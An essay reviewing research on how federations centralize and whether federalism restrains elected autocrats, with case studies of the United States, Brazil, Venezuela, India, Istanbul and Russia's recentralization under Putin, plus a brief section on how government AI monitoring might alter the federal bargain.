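The political scientist William Riker, in *Federalism* (1964), held that federations start as bargains among politicians who want a larger territory or a stronger defense. The party system then determines how the bargain develops, as in Weingast's contrast between Mexico and Brazil. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) extends a similar idea beyond federations. Successful autocrats make local leaders depend on the center for favors, whereas in successful democracies national leaders depend on local groups, and a capable local leader can become a rival for national office.

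The German finance official Johannes Popitz thought money drove centralization. In the 1920s he formulated what is now known as Popitz's law, that the central budget attracts an ever larger share of public spending. The usual reasoning is that the center controls the fastest-growing taxes, such as income tax, while citizens come to expect similar services wherever they live and poorer regions cannot pay for them. In late 1932 Popitz took charge of the Prussian finance ministry as one of the commissioners the national government had put over that state.

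Wars and economic crises give national governments an occasion to centralize. In 1942 the Australian government took over income taxation from the states as a wartime measure, and the states have not levied the tax since. Courts can help or hinder centralization. Australia's High Court upheld the 1942 scheme within months, and from 1937 the US Supreme Court read Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce very broadly. Until 1949, Canada's final court of appeal was a committee in London that tended to favor the provinces. De Figueiredo and Weingast cite research finding that the US Supreme Court has been better at policing the states than at policing the national government.

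### Measuring two centuries of centralization

For a long time nobody could test these explanations properly, because nobody had measured how centralized federations were over time. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, scored Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States at ten-year intervals from each federation's founding to 2010. In each of 22 policy fields, from agriculture to transport, they rated who made the laws and who carried them out on a scale from 1 (the center alone) to 7 (the units alone). They also scored five measures of fiscal autonomy, for a total of 3,871 scores.

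Five of the six federations became more centralized in every dimension. In Australia and Switzerland, every change in lawmaking power was toward the center, as were 89 percent of those in the United States. Most shifts were small, with more than three quarters of the changes in lawmaking power moving a policy field by a single point on the seven-point scale.

Canada decentralized instead. It began as the most centralized of the four federations founded before the First World War, and by 2010 it was the least centralized of all six. Dardanelli and colleagues attribute this mainly to the many people in Quebec who regard their province as a nation, but also to the provinces being few, mostly large and only weakly integrated economically.

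The team found only limited support for the rise of national parties as an explanation for these patterns. Switzerland and the United States centralized heavily with fairly weak national parties, and in India the decline of national parties did not return a comparable amount of power to the states. Wars and crises often coincided with bursts of centralization, but much of it happened without them, and after some wars the old arrangements largely came back. Courts mattered a great deal in Australia, Canada and the United States, though judges seldom stray far from public opinion for long. Citizens' growing identification with the whole country and their rising expectations of government fit most of the cases.

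Popitz's law held up less well than its reputation suggests. In most of these countries, money moved toward the center less than lawmaking did, although Australia and Germany fit the law better.

The team also found that constitutional safeguards, such as reserving all unlisted powers to the units or requiring a referendum to amend the constitution, had no clear effect on the extent of centralization. The Swiss, who vote on every amendment, approved one transfer of power after another. Six countries are too few to prove that such rules never matter, and the scores rest partly on the researchers' judgment. Still, the result should worry anyone who relies mainly on a constitution's text to restrain a central government.

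Centralization of this kind differs from central capture. Courts, opponents and voters may thoroughly check a national government with wide powers, as they do in Switzerland. In Switzerland and the United States, the center took over much of the lawmaking but left much of the work to cantons and states, so their officials increasingly carried out national policies. Schools and law enforcement were still the most decentralized fields in 2010. Cantons and states lost legal authority but kept the officials and police on whom the center's laws depend, which may make refusal to carry out those laws harder to justify but more effective.

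*Authoritarianism, democracy and de/Centralization in federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2023) scores how centralized Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan were in every year up to 2020. All five have moved between democracy and authoritarian rule, and all were more centralized in policy in 2020 than at their founding, but by very different amounts. Argentina's average score for lawmaking fell by 2.38 points from an initial 4.79, while Pakistan's fell by only 0.36. Between 1970 and 2020, however, all five became less centralized in policy.

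Regime changes affected provincial elections much more than policy powers, and affected fiscal autonomy least. Scores for whether citizens elected their own provincial governments often moved from one end of the scale to the other within a year, as new rulers abolished elected bodies and later ones restored them. New autocrats rarely seem to change which powers provinces hold, because they can choose the people who exercise them, as Papen did in Prussia.

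Pakistan shows that provinces can have broad lawmaking powers and still be subject to central interference. By 2020 its provinces had more lawmaking autonomy than the units of all six continuously democratic federations except Canada, according to the Centre on Constitutional Change's *Federalism and Regime Change* (2024). Much of that autonomy came from a 2010 constitutional amendment. But the provinces had little say over their own constitutions, and the central government still manipulated their elections significantly.

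According to the same summary, Quebec's threat to secede probably helped to restrain the Canadian government, whereas Biafra's attempted secession from Nigeria in 1967 and Bangladesh's successful secession from Pakistan in 1971 appear to have strengthened the center in both countries. In the model's terms, the difference is how much a unit would lose by leaving. Quebec voted on sovereignty in 1980 and 1995 without expecting an invasion, so its threat was believable and fairly low-risk. In Nigeria and Pakistan the center went to war, and a government at war gathers soldiers, money and emergency powers that it can also use against the units that stayed.

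The data show centralization happening in small steps, which points to a weakness in any trigger for resistance. States may agree to resist if the center abolishes their governments, but they are less likely to agree that a one-point shift in one policy field justifies resistance. A center can gain a lot of power through such steps. In a democracy, the states may have welcomed each one, and no one need have intended the result. The danger is that exit becomes harder with these steps, and the states find out how much they have given up only when a national government they distrust comes to power.

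### AI monitoring and the federal bargain

De Figueiredo and Weingast's model long predates central governments' ability to use AI on tax returns and payment records, so applying it to AI is an inference. AI would most directly affect q, the chance of catching a state that does not pay its share. If the center catches one shirker in ten, the fine must exceed ten units to deter shirking. If it catches four in five, the fine need only exceed 1.25 units. Smaller fines take less power to impose, so the states could grant the center a smaller z and would face a lower exit cost. On this reading, AI lets a weaker center do the same job, and a federation designed today could be looser than one designed in 1787.

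But better information also makes it easier for a central government to take from its provinces, which is partly why China's provinces were safer once Beijing had lost its planning apparatus. De Figueiredo and Weingast add that Beijing could then promise more credibly to leave them alone, since it no longer knew enough to interfere in detail. In the model, q serves only to catch cheating. In a real country, the central government can use the same records to find which province has money left to take, so a higher q probably comes with a higher z.

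AI could also raise or lower what a province would lose by leaving the federation. A province whose hospitals, tax office and payment systems run on AI services that the center controls would lose a great deal by falling out with it. A province that runs its own systems might lose less by separating than it would have before. AI could also change how much the center loses by punishing a province. Erturk, an economist at the University of Utah, argues that a state's threats are credible only if it can bear the losses from carrying them out, and that elites who refuse together can increase those losses. Madison argued along these lines when he compared the numbers of soldiers and militiamen. If machines replace many of the people needed to carry out a threat, joint refusal will hurt the center less and its threats will be easier to believe.

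The effect of AI also depends on who sees the evidence it produces. In the model, shirkers are exposed by chance and every state sees the result, so all of them can tell whether the center has fined an innocent state. If the center instead ran the detection system and kept the evidence to itself, it could falsely accuse a troublesome state of cheating, and the others would not know whether to protest. Their threat to stop contributing would then no longer deter the center from imposing unjust fines.

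AI might strengthen the units more than the center if all of them could see the evidence of who has paid. With θ at 1.5 and δ at 0.9, states that could see one another's payments would hardly need a center to enforce them. If ten states share the benefits equally, a state that shirks gains 1.35 once before the others stop paying, while a state that keeps paying gains 0.5 every round, worth 5 in all. The center's policing is valuable because payments are normally hidden. AI that audits contributions and publishes the results to every unit would remove part of the reason for a strong center, and it could also check the center's own accounts. A national government has obvious reasons not to build such a system, so the units would probably have to insist on it or build it themselves.

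## Whether federalism has stopped elected autocrats

Madison predicted joint resistance by the states in *The Federalist* no. 46, and about a week later he made a more general case for divided power in no. 51. The Constitution divided power between the national government and the states, and split each of these governments into branches. Madison called this "a double security" for the people's rights, because the governments would control each other while each also controlled itself.

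William Riker wrote in 1964, when Southern states still kept many Black citizens from voting, that anyone who disapproved of racism in the United States "should disapprove of federalism". The problem is wider than the American South. *What Can Latin America Tell Us about Subnational Democratic Erosion* (2025) describes extensive research on regions that remained undemocratic after their countries became democracies. In the United States, according to Protect Democracy's *How did we get here*, state governments now use gerrymandering and voting restrictions to tilt elections toward their national party. A state strong enough to defy an autocrat in the capital may also be strong enough to help one, or to produce its own. This does not refute Madison, since the same autonomy can protect opponents of a national autocrat, but it means that the effect of federalism has to be judged from what has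 happened in practice.

### Federal and unitary democracies compared

Most elected autocrats come to power through reasonably fair elections, then make themselves hard to remove by weakening the courts, the press and the election authorities. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding. It often ends in competitive authoritarianism, in which opposition parties still run for office but the ruler's use of the state makes the contest unfair.

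Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak (2024), in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, compared 105 countries that were established democracies at some point between 1974 and 2021. A country counted as established if it had at least eight democratic years in a row. They identified backsliding with scores from V-Dem, a research project in which experts rate each country's institutions, and kept only the cases that at least two other democracy indices confirmed.

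Four of the 18 federal democracies backslid (22 percent), as did 17 of the 87 unitary ones (20 percent). Half of the federal backsliders became autocracies, compared with 53 percent of the unitary ones. Backsliding was somewhat faster and more severe in the federations. None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither was the link between backsliding and how much authority a country's regions held.

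These results rule out the idea that a federal constitution reliably protects democracy, but a modest benefit remains possible. Only four federal countries backslid, so even a one-third reduction in the risk would probably have gone undetected.

Kaufman and colleagues argue that federalism hinders a would-be autocrat only under two demanding conditions. States must have real power over areas such as courts, police, elections and public services, and enough states must be controlled by opposition parties or by independent members of the leader's own party. The researchers then examined the four federations that had backslid.

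### The United States, Brazil, Venezuela and India

In the United States, both conditions held in 2020. Republicans fully controlled 22 states, which together had 219 electoral votes, short of the 270 needed to win the presidency. After Donald Trump lost, he pressed Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, and Raffensperger refused. Trump and his allies filed 62 lawsuits over the election, most of them in state courts, and lost 61. Trump would have had fewer people to win over if the country had had a single national election agency and a more centralized judiciary.

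The states protected the 2020 vote count, but protecting an honest count does not stop a leader from winning a later election. Trump won in 2024 and returned to office in January 2025. Since then, the federal government has clashed repeatedly with Democratic-led states and cities, including over the federal deployments in Portland, Chicago and Minneapolis that *Agonistic Federalism* (2026) describes.

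Brazil's governors command the state military police and control large budgets. When Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019, 13 of the 27 governors were his allies, but several broke with him. Most governors imposed pandemic restrictions that he opposed. In 2021, 25 governors pledged to keep the state police within the law, while many officers were joining rallies for Bolsonaro. He narrowly lost the 2022 election, and his allies among the governors soon acknowledged the result.

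Brazil fits the theory less neatly than the United States because national courts run its elections, and those courts defended the result most directly. Kaufman and colleagues reply that Bolsonaro could not capture the courts because he had no disciplined majority in Congress, where parties depend on local political machines. That is plausible, but it makes federalism an indirect cause. The electoral court later barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030, and in September 2025 the supreme court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

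*The Last Check on Presidential Power?* (Álvarez Díaz, González and Nazareno, 2024) argues that governors in Brazil and Argentina resisted their presidents mainly to protect their own budgets and political independence. In Argentina, President Javier Milei had to drop the most radical parts of his program to get his main bill through Congress. Self-interest is probably a more dependable motive than commitment to democracy, but a president can also buy off governors who act on it.

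Venezuela had elected its governors only since 1989. When Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, the states depended on the central government for almost all their money, and the central government ran the courts and the elections. Chávez enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and sent oil revenue to local councils that he controlled. Opposition governors' police forces were much weaker than the National Guard, which had about 33,000 members.

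Several of Hugo Chávez's challengers in Venezuela rose through governorships. Manuel Rosales, governor of the oil state of Zulia, ran against him in 2006, and Henrique Capriles of Miranda ran in 2012. Rosales fled abroad in 2009 to escape corruption charges. No governor or election ended the rule of Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, who held power until American forces captured him in January 2026.

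India's states are stronger than Venezuela's, but the constitution lets the center suspend a state's government and rule it directly. Narendra Modi's government did this to two states in 2016, and the Supreme Court reversed it both times. His party, the BJP, governed five states in 2013 and 21 of 29, alone or in coalition, by March 2018. Some opposition states refused to carry out a citizenship law and a national register of citizens that critics called discriminatory. They slowed Modi's program but could not stop it. In 2019 he ended the statehood of Jammu and Kashmir. By the measure Kaufman and colleagues use, India had become an autocracy by that year, though some specialists disagree.

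The BJP lost its majority in India's 2024 election and had to form a coalition. In *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding*, Fiseha, McCulloch and colleagues (2025) hope the coalition will check Modi's plans. Two of his main partners are regional parties, from Andhra Pradesh and Bihar, so India's states may restrain him more through the national parliament than by refusing orders.

The four cases fit the theory, but they cannot show which condition matters more, because the United States and Brazil met both and Venezuela and India met neither. Popularity is another possible explanation. Chávez, helped by an oil boom, won state elections as well as national ones, and so did Modi. A leader with that much support might have overcome the checks on his power no matter who governed the states.

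### What winning a state does for the opposition

Michel (2024), in *The Subnational Roots of Democratic Stability*, tried to separate the effect of holding office from that of being popular. He collected election results for the highest subnational offices, mainly governorships and important mayoralties, in 84 democracies between 1990 and 2021, and examined what happened to national checks in the year after each election.

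Where opposition parties held more subnational offices, the national parliament checked the government more and the government violated the constitution less. Courts did not become noticeably stronger. The effects were small. A rise of one standard deviation in opposition control moved the scores by 2 to 5 percent of a standard deviation. The effect on overall checks also appeared in countries without a federal constitution, and it remained when Michel controlled for the governing parties' national vote.

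His explanation is that holding a governorship or large city gives a party jobs to fill, money to spend and a chance to show voters that it can govern, all of which help it in later elections. Ambitious members of parliament also stay loyal because they can hope to run for those offices, and loyal members are more willing to challenge the government.

Michel studied very close elections in 18 Latin American democracies to test whether holding a governorship itself wins a party votes. A party that wins a governorship easily will probably also do well in that state in the next national election, but perhaps only because people there like the party. Luck may decide a race won by a fraction of a point, so states that the opposition barely won should resemble those it barely lost in everything except who governs them. Any later difference between the two groups can then be attributed to holding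 the office.

Michel studied 189 races in which an opposition party and a governing party finished within 3.5 percentage points of each other, counting only those two parties' votes. The opposition won 94 and lost 95. He fitted a curve to the results on each side of the tie and measured the jump between the two curves. At the next election for the lower house of the national parliament, opposition parties that had barely won a state received 17.3 points more of that state's vote than those that had barely lost.

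The two groups of states were similar in income, population and earlier political competition, and Michel found no sign that governing parties were rigging close counts. The size of the gain is much less certain. If holding office made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten. When he included races decided by up to 10 points, the estimate fell to 12.1 points. He also cites a study of Brazilian mayors that found a gain of only about 2 percent, although mayors rank below governors and attract less attention. Holding a state seems likely to help the opposition, but probably by less than 17 points.

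### Why both studies can be right

Kaufman and colleagues ask whether a country has a federal constitution, while Michel asks who holds office below the national level. A federation's ruling party can govern nearly every state, as India's almost did in 2018, and a unitary country can have opposition mayors in its largest cities. Michel's measure is close to the second of Kaufman and colleagues' two conditions.

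The two studies also measure different things. Kaufman and colleagues look for the onset and depth of backsliding, which affected only 21 countries in nearly half a century, while Michel looks for small year-to-year changes, which are much easier to detect. A small annual gain in parliamentary oversight might eventually prevent a collapse, but neither study shows that it does.

Kaufman and colleagues disagree with Michel about unitary countries. They think subnational governments need substantial powers to stop an autocrat, while Michel finds benefits even where those powers are weak. The disagreement shrinks if there are two ways of resisting. Refusing to rig a count or lend out the police requires control over elections or police, whereas building up a rival party mainly requires a visible office and a budget, which a mayor in a unitary country may have. But resisting through a rival party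 depends on the next national election being winnable, and Michel's close-race results do not cover countries where a leader is already dismantling democracy.

### Punishment and delay

Gardner (2026), in *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?*, is more pessimistic. He expects a steadily worsening conflict between an authoritarian center and democratic states over basic political commitments. In the evidence he reviews, subnational governments often resist, and authoritarian centers tend to punish and suppress them for it. He accepts that resistance may occasionally succeed, but thinks competitive authoritarianism is the most likely result whether a country is federal or unitary.

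Venezuela fits his account, and Ethiopia is an extreme example. Its government went to war with the region of Tigray in 2020 and put nearly all of the country's regions under emergency rule, as Fiseha and colleagues describe. But Ethiopia had never been a democracy, so its case is weak evidence of how far an elected leader would go.

In an interview with Gulan (2026), a Kurdish magazine, Gardner allowed that federalism might delay authoritarian rule, for a time that depends on how the constitution distributes authority, what officials want, the resources on each side and public opinion. He suspected that autocrats are slowed most by their need to look democratic, a need unrelated to federalism. One of Michel's figures supports this suspicion. Among 2,804 yearly observations of democracies, Michel found only four in which a country that elected regional or local officials had stopped doing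 so a year later.

Rocco and Nolette (2026), in *Making Federalism Work (for Democracy)*, also doubt that federalism's formal structure does much by itself. But they argue that it gives state and local politicians legal, fiscal and organizational resources to use against an authoritarian center. Officials could use their existing powers to show people how the center's actions harm them, to make those actions harder to carry out and to make dissent safer. This would require rebuilding local civic organizations, and success would depend on "political choices rather than structural guarantees".

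Both positions expect the outcome to depend on what officials do, and they differ mainly over how much official resistance can achieve. Delaying a leader's consolidation of power helps more when he must still face an election he does not control. Bolsonaro had to face voters after four years, so the governors needed only to keep him from consolidating power until then. Venezuela's opposition governors held some states throughout Chávez's presidency, but by 2006 he controlled the body that ran the elections, so further delay gained them much less.

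### Istanbul

Turkey is a unitary state, so Istanbul, its largest city, shows how far an opposition can get with a mayoralty but no federal protection. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan began his rise as the city's mayor. Ekrem İmamoğlu of the opposition Republican People's Party won the office in 2019. The election board annulled the result, and he won the rerun by a far larger margin. He won re-election in March 2024.

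As Michel's theory predicts, serving as mayor of Istanbul turned İmamoğlu from a little-known district mayor into Erdoğan's most prominent rival. In March 2025, when his party was about to choose him as its presidential candidate, Istanbul University annulled his degree. Presidential candidates must have a university degree. Police detained him the next day, and a court then jailed him pending trial for corruption.

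The corruption case against Ekrem İmamoğlu and Istanbul's city government has 400 defendants, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Ekrem Imamoglu?* (2026), and hearings were continuing in November 2026. Meanwhile, two other courts have each sentenced him to two years and one month in prison and banned him from politics. The September sentence was for insulting another mayor, a charge of which he had twice been acquitted, as Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu handed jail term, political ban in insult case* reports. The November sentence, which he can appeal, concerned his party's 2023 convention, according to Reuters' *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed Istanbul mayor* (2026).

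İmamoğlu's position resembles that of Rosales in Venezuela. Governing a city or state can make someone a serious candidate without protecting them from national prosecutors and courts. Running a large city also involves contracts and thousands of hires, which give prosecutors plenty to investigate. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government put pressure on opposition-run Budapest through its budget, whereas in Turkey the pressure fell on the mayor himself.

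Removing the mayor did not immediately give Erdoğan control of Istanbul. Turkish law lets the government appoint its own trustee when a mayor faces terrorism charges, as it has done in many Kurdish towns. İmamoğlu was detained for alleged corruption, so the city council chose the acting mayor, a member of his party. If one of the bans becomes final, the council will elect a new mayor, and The National's *Istanbul mayor faces ban from politics in boost for Erdogan* (2026) suggests that Erdoğan's supporters could then take control.

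## Recentralization from above, as in Russia

Unlike Istanbul's mayor, Russia's governors had a federal constitution behind them. By the late 1990s they were also elected, held seats in the national parliament and, in many cases, had a treaty with the president. Moscow used troops only in Chechnya, but it took back most of this autonomy within five years of Vladimir Putin's election in 2000 and much of the rest over the next twenty years.

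### How the regions gained power

Russia was a Soviet republic until 1991 and helped break up the Soviet Union by being among the first to stop paying into the common budget. Its own regions then did much the same. *To recentralise or decentralise* (Solanko and Tekoniemi, 2005) describes how many of them set their own taxes, passed laws that contradicted federal ones and kept money they owed to Moscow. President Boris Yeltsin had told them to "Grab all the power you want."

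After the 1993 constitution, Yeltsin negotiated treaties with individual regions. By 1998 about 40 of them had one and another 14 were preparing one (Watts 2007, *Decentralization and Recentralization*). The richest republics (regions home to a non-Russian people) won the best terms, including the right to keep taxes collected on their territory. Elected governors sat in the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, and could often choose who ran the local branches of federal agencies, sometimes including the security service. Yeltsin needed their support to win re-election in 1996.

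The regions controlled little money. Orttung (2001), in *Putin's Federal Reform Package*, puts the revenue they could raise without Moscow's permission at 7 to 8 percent. Watts's broader measure, which includes non-tax income, gives 17 percent in 2000, compared with 55 percent for Australian states and 80 percent for Canadian provinces. Governors could withhold federal taxes while nobody enforced the law, but they had almost no legal right to levy their own. Much of the regions' power therefore depended on a weak president who needed votes.

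They also had little practice acting together. Groups of regions formed alliances, which in 1994 won the right to comment on bills that affected them. But each region cared more about its own deal with Moscow, and the alliances never became a serious political force.

### Moscow's case for change

Chechnya declared independence in 1991 and fought off the federal army between 1994 and 1996. With the Soviet collapse so recent, officials in Moscow feared that other republics would follow. They also had a good economic argument for recentralizing. When the government defaulted on its debts in August 1998, several regions restricted sales of food to the rest of the country, which violates the common-market condition in Weingast's theory. The International Monetary Fund and others were pressing for clearer rules on who taxed and who paid.

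In 1999 a group of regional leaders backed their own party, Fatherland–All Russia, in the parliamentary election. The Kremlin's new party, Unity, beat it, and many of the leaders quickly offered to cooperate with the winner. Putin, then prime minister, had already become popular by waging the renewed war in Chechnya. Russia needed uniform tax rules and a way to enforce federal law, but neither required ending elections for governors.

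### The governors lose their veto, 2000 to 2002

In May 2000 Putin grouped the regions into seven federal districts that matched the country's military districts, and appointed an envoy to each. All but one of the envoys came from the army, the security services or similar bodies. According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, Moscow then reorganized the local branches of the police, prosecutors and tax inspectors around the new districts to make them less dependent on governors. From 2001 the president could appoint a region's police chief over the governor's objections. The regions thus lost their influence over federal officials and police. Putin created the districts by decree, so the governors had no vote in which to oppose them together. The new boundaries also split up regions that had been cooperating, notably in the Urals.

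Removing the governors from the Federation Council required a law, which the council vetoed in June 2000. The lower house could override the veto with 300 of its 450 votes. Some governors threatened to go to the Constitutional Court. Their case was weak because the constitution requires only that each region send one representative of its executive and one of its legislature, as the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reported at the time. The bill became law that August, and the governors had to leave by the start of 2002.

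The governors lost their seats in the Federation Council, the one body where they could jointly block a law, and with them their legal immunity. In return Putin offered them a State Council, which could only advise him. He soon pressed the seven governors on its presidium to give up their Federation Council seats early as an example to the others (PONARS Eurasia).

Another law of 2000 let the president remove a governor who broke federal law, but SWP, a German research institute, estimated that the procedure would take 7 to 23 months and knew of no case where it had been used. Solanko and Tekoniemi think the law's main effect was psychological. In 2001 parliament banned regional parties, depriving governors of a way to organize voters.

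Moscow also persuaded 34 regions to end their treaties in 2001 and 2002. Each treaty gave one region privileges at the others' expense, so regions without treaties had little reason to defend them. The early American states could all appeal to the same constitution when they disagreed with the center. Russia's constitution was deliberately vague about the division of powers, and the treaties that filled the gaps differed from region to region.

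### Oil and tax money

Until 2002, mineral-producing regions kept 60 percent of extraction taxes. For oil, their share fell to 20 percent in 2002, 15 percent in 2003 and 5 percent in 2005, according to Kurlyandskaya, then director of the Center for Fiscal Policy in Moscow. From 2004 the federal government took all of the tax on gas. It also took all of the value-added tax, which had supplied about 8 percent of regional revenue in 2000.

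The oil regions could expect little help from the others. In 2001 the three main ones collected almost five times as much tax per person as the rest did on average. Kurlyandskaya explains that the government needed money to support poorer regions and wanted to save part of the windfall from rising prices. She says about half of the federal oil and gas revenue went back to regional budgets as transfers. Regions also received nearly all income tax from 2001 and a growing share of profit tax, and most balanced their budgets while the economy boomed. The change cost them little at first, but it made them more dependent on decisions made in Moscow.

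Russia's regions have become more financially dependent on the federal government. In 2025 the federal budget took 57 percent of the taxes collected in the regions, the highest share on record, and about 70 percent in those with large oil and gas industries, according to Bartosiewicz's *Testing the limits*. Since the early 2010s the finance ministry has also been replacing regions' bank debts with cheaper federal loans. These loans reduce interest payments but give Moscow more control over the regions. By January 2026, 36 regions owed money only to the federal government.

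### Appointed governors, then filtered elections

In September 2004 militants demanding a Russian withdrawal from Chechnya seized a school in Beslan, in the North Caucasus, and more than 330 people died. Less than two weeks later, Putin announced that he would nominate governors himself, subject to confirmation by regional legislatures. Solanko and Tekoniemi find it hard to see how this could prevent terrorism, and note that some of the plans evidently predated the attack. The new law also let him dismiss a governor immediately. In March 2005 he sacked the governor of Koryakia, in the far east, after the region's heating supply failed.

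Without elections, the governors no longer had their own mandate. Few protested, partly because appointment freed them from term limits and from elections they might lose. Many asked Putin to reappoint them before their terms ended.

Direct elections for governor returned in 2012, after large protests over a parliamentary election, but with a "municipal filter" that requires candidates to collect signatures from between 5 and 10 percent of local councillors, most of whom belong to the ruling party, United Russia. The Kremlin also began sending young administrators to run regions where they had no ties. *The Kremlin's Balancing Act* (Tóth-Czifra, 2025) describes how the Kremlin trained many of them at a special school, judged them by performance targets and promised promotion to those who did well. Because their promotion depends on the Kremlin, these governors have little to gain from a region's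 loyalty.

Opposition candidates could still occasionally win. In 2018 Sergei Furgal, of the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party, beat United Russia's governor in Khabarovsk, on the Pacific coast, with about 70 percent of the vote. In July 2020 federal agents arrested him over murders dating from 2004 and 2005 and flew him to Moscow. Tens of thousands marched in his support for weeks. Putin replaced him with an outsider from the same party, and in 2023 a court sentenced Furgal to 22 years in prison. Whatever the merits of the charges, his election gave him no control over the police or prosecutors, and no other governor took his side.

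### Tatarstan, the courts and the town halls

By 2017, Tatarstan, an oil-producing republic on the Volga, was the only region that still had a treaty. Its parliament asked Putin to extend it, but Moscow let it expire that summer. Later that year, federal prosecutors made the republic's schools stop requiring Tatar lessons.

The constitutional amendments of 2020 brought regional and local authorities into a "unified system of public power" and let the president ask the Constitutional Court to strike down a regional law before the governor promulgates it. Amendments of this kind need the approval of two thirds of regional legislatures, which gave the regions a formal veto. All 85 legislatures that Moscow counted approved them within days. United Russia dominated nearly all of these legislatures, so their consent was a formality, like the Reichsrat's in Nazi Germany.

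A law passed that December abolished the constitutional courts that some fifteen regions had set up, with effect from 2023. One of these courts had caused trouble in 2018, when the head of Ingushetia, a small republic in the North Caucasus, agreed to exchange land with Chechnya and thousands of people protested. The court ruled that the exchange needed a referendum, but the federal Constitutional Court overruled it five weeks later. Most regions had never had such a court to defend.

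In 2021 a further law made governors easier to dismiss and gave the center a say in appointing key regional ministers. A companion bill on local government proposed to abolish about 18,000 local authorities and give governors more power over mayors. Cities had already lost much of their independence. By November 2024 only four regional capitals still elected their mayors directly, according to Tóth-Czifra.

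Tatarstan and several other regions objected to the bill, and parliament shelved it in 2022. The version that Putin signed in March 2025 let each region decide whether to keep the lower tier of local councils. This concession shows that regional leaders can still bargain, but they had less reason to resist the rest of the law, which strengthened governors against mayors. In the Altai Republic in Siberia, the governor, an outsider, chose to abolish the village councils and went ahead even after residents blocked a federal highway in June 2025.

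### Was the center too weak, or too free?

Blanchard and Shleifer's case that Moscow was too weak rests on a simple model from December 1999. A local government can either help new firms or protect old ones, and it helps new firms if

p × a × y > b

where y is the extra revenue from growth, a is the share of it that the local government keeps, and b is what its officials gain from protecting old firms. The remaining term, p, measures how much likelier they are to stay in office if they choose growth. Suppose growth would bring in 10 rubles, of which the region keeps half, while protecting old firms is worth 6 to its officials. They will choose growth only if p is above 1.2. Raising their share to 70 percent would also be enough, provided that choosing growth does not cost them votes.

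Estimates suggested that Russian regions kept about as much of their extra revenue as Chinese provinces did, so Blanchard and Shleifer focused on p, a governor's chance of staying in power if he fosters growth divided by his chance if he stifles it. In China, where the party chose the governors, p was high. Russian governors answered to voters, and old firms could organize more effectively than firms that did not yet exist, so p was arguably below 1. In a note added after Putin took office, they observe that his policies toward governors aimed to raise p.

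Putin gained control over the governors, but this did not reliably make them favor growth. The economy grew quickly until 2008, but it had started to recover before his reforms, and rising oil prices helped a great deal. Since 2013, with Moscow's hold over governors much firmer, it has mostly grown slowly. Blanchard and Shleifer assumed that the center wanted growth, which they thought reasonable for a country leaving communism. But a center that can sack governors can make them pursue whatever it wants. In December 2024, the Kremlin set them targets that included raising the birth rate. It also expects them to lead United Russia's campaigns and help pay for the war in Ukraine.

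De Figueiredo and Weingast's model points to a different gap, the lack of limits on central power that the regions could enforce together. A later paper, *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, applies the model to Russia. It compares the country to the United States under the Articles of Confederation, but warns that if the center were too strong, the regions would gain nothing from belonging to the federation.

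Recent budgets fit this warning. In 2025 the federal government raised the corporate tax rate from 20 to 25 percent and kept the extra five points. The regions' combined deficit reached a record 1.5 trillion rubles, about 20 billion dollars, although the federal government had forecast 300 billion rubles. Bartosiewicz reports that the regions spend at least 840 billion rubles a year on army recruitment and benefits for soldiers and their families. Regional health spending rose by only 12 percent between 2021 and 2025, while prices rose by nearly 50 percent.

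No region has tried to leave or openly stopped paying. The exit cost in the model can explain this, since the wars in Chechnya made that cost plain. Sanctions and the war in Ukraine would have strained regional budgets under any constitution, so budget figures alone cannot settle the argument. But on balance, events since 2001 favor de Figueiredo and Weingast. Blanchard and Shleifer were probably right that Moscow was too weak in 1999, but a stronger Moscow did not by itself produce the federation they hoped for. They had warned that centralization might come through the suspension of democracy, and thought competitive national parties would be more compatible with freedom.

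### Networks and records

Since the main steps of recentralization, Moscow has also gained technical control over the regions' communications. A 2019 law made internet providers install equipment that lets the federal regulator, Roskomnadzor, filter traffic. A governor who wanted to keep the region online would have no authority over that equipment.

Mobile internet shutdowns have become routine since mid-2025. Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) cites a monitoring project, based largely on user reports, that counts about 2,000 a month. The official reason is that Ukrainian drones use mobile networks to navigate. But journalists found that only about 40 percent of the first shutdowns coincided with drone attacks, and some occurred in Siberia and the Far East. This does not prove a political motive, since the authorities may have ordered the other shutdowns as a precaution.

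Some shutdowns now hit several regions or phone companies at once. Amnezia, which makes software for getting around internet blocks, recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026 (Pedler, 2026, *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*). The company sees the simultaneous shutdowns as a sign that the state is centralizing control over providers. A man in Vologda, north of Moscow, told Pedler that his mother's phone company had said it was only following orders from higher authorities. In some places phones can reach only websites on an approved list. The shutdowns also delay or block warnings of the drone attacks they are meant to stop, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*.

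The authorities have also restricted communications during regional protests. Mobile internet failed in Ingushetia during the 2018 protests over the land exchange. In January 2024 thousands of people gathered in Baymak, a town in the republic of Bashkortostan, where a court was sentencing Fail Alsynov, a campaigner for the Bashkir language and against mining. Riot police dispersed them, WhatsApp and Telegram stopped working properly in the republic, and prosecutors later charged dozens of people. The case against Alsynov had begun with a complaint by Bashkortostan's leader, Radiy Khabirov, so the protesters faced their regional government as well as Moscow and had no institution of their own to turn to.

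Central databases weaken governors less visibly. Governors used to have considerable influence over what Moscow learned about their regions. Tóth-Czifra describes how the center has expanded digital surveillance and the monitoring of residents' complaints, which lets it learn about a region without relying on the governor's reports. A 2023 law also created a national electronic register of men liable for military service, which draws on federal databases and allows the state to issue summonses online. This work once depended on paper files in local enlistment offices.

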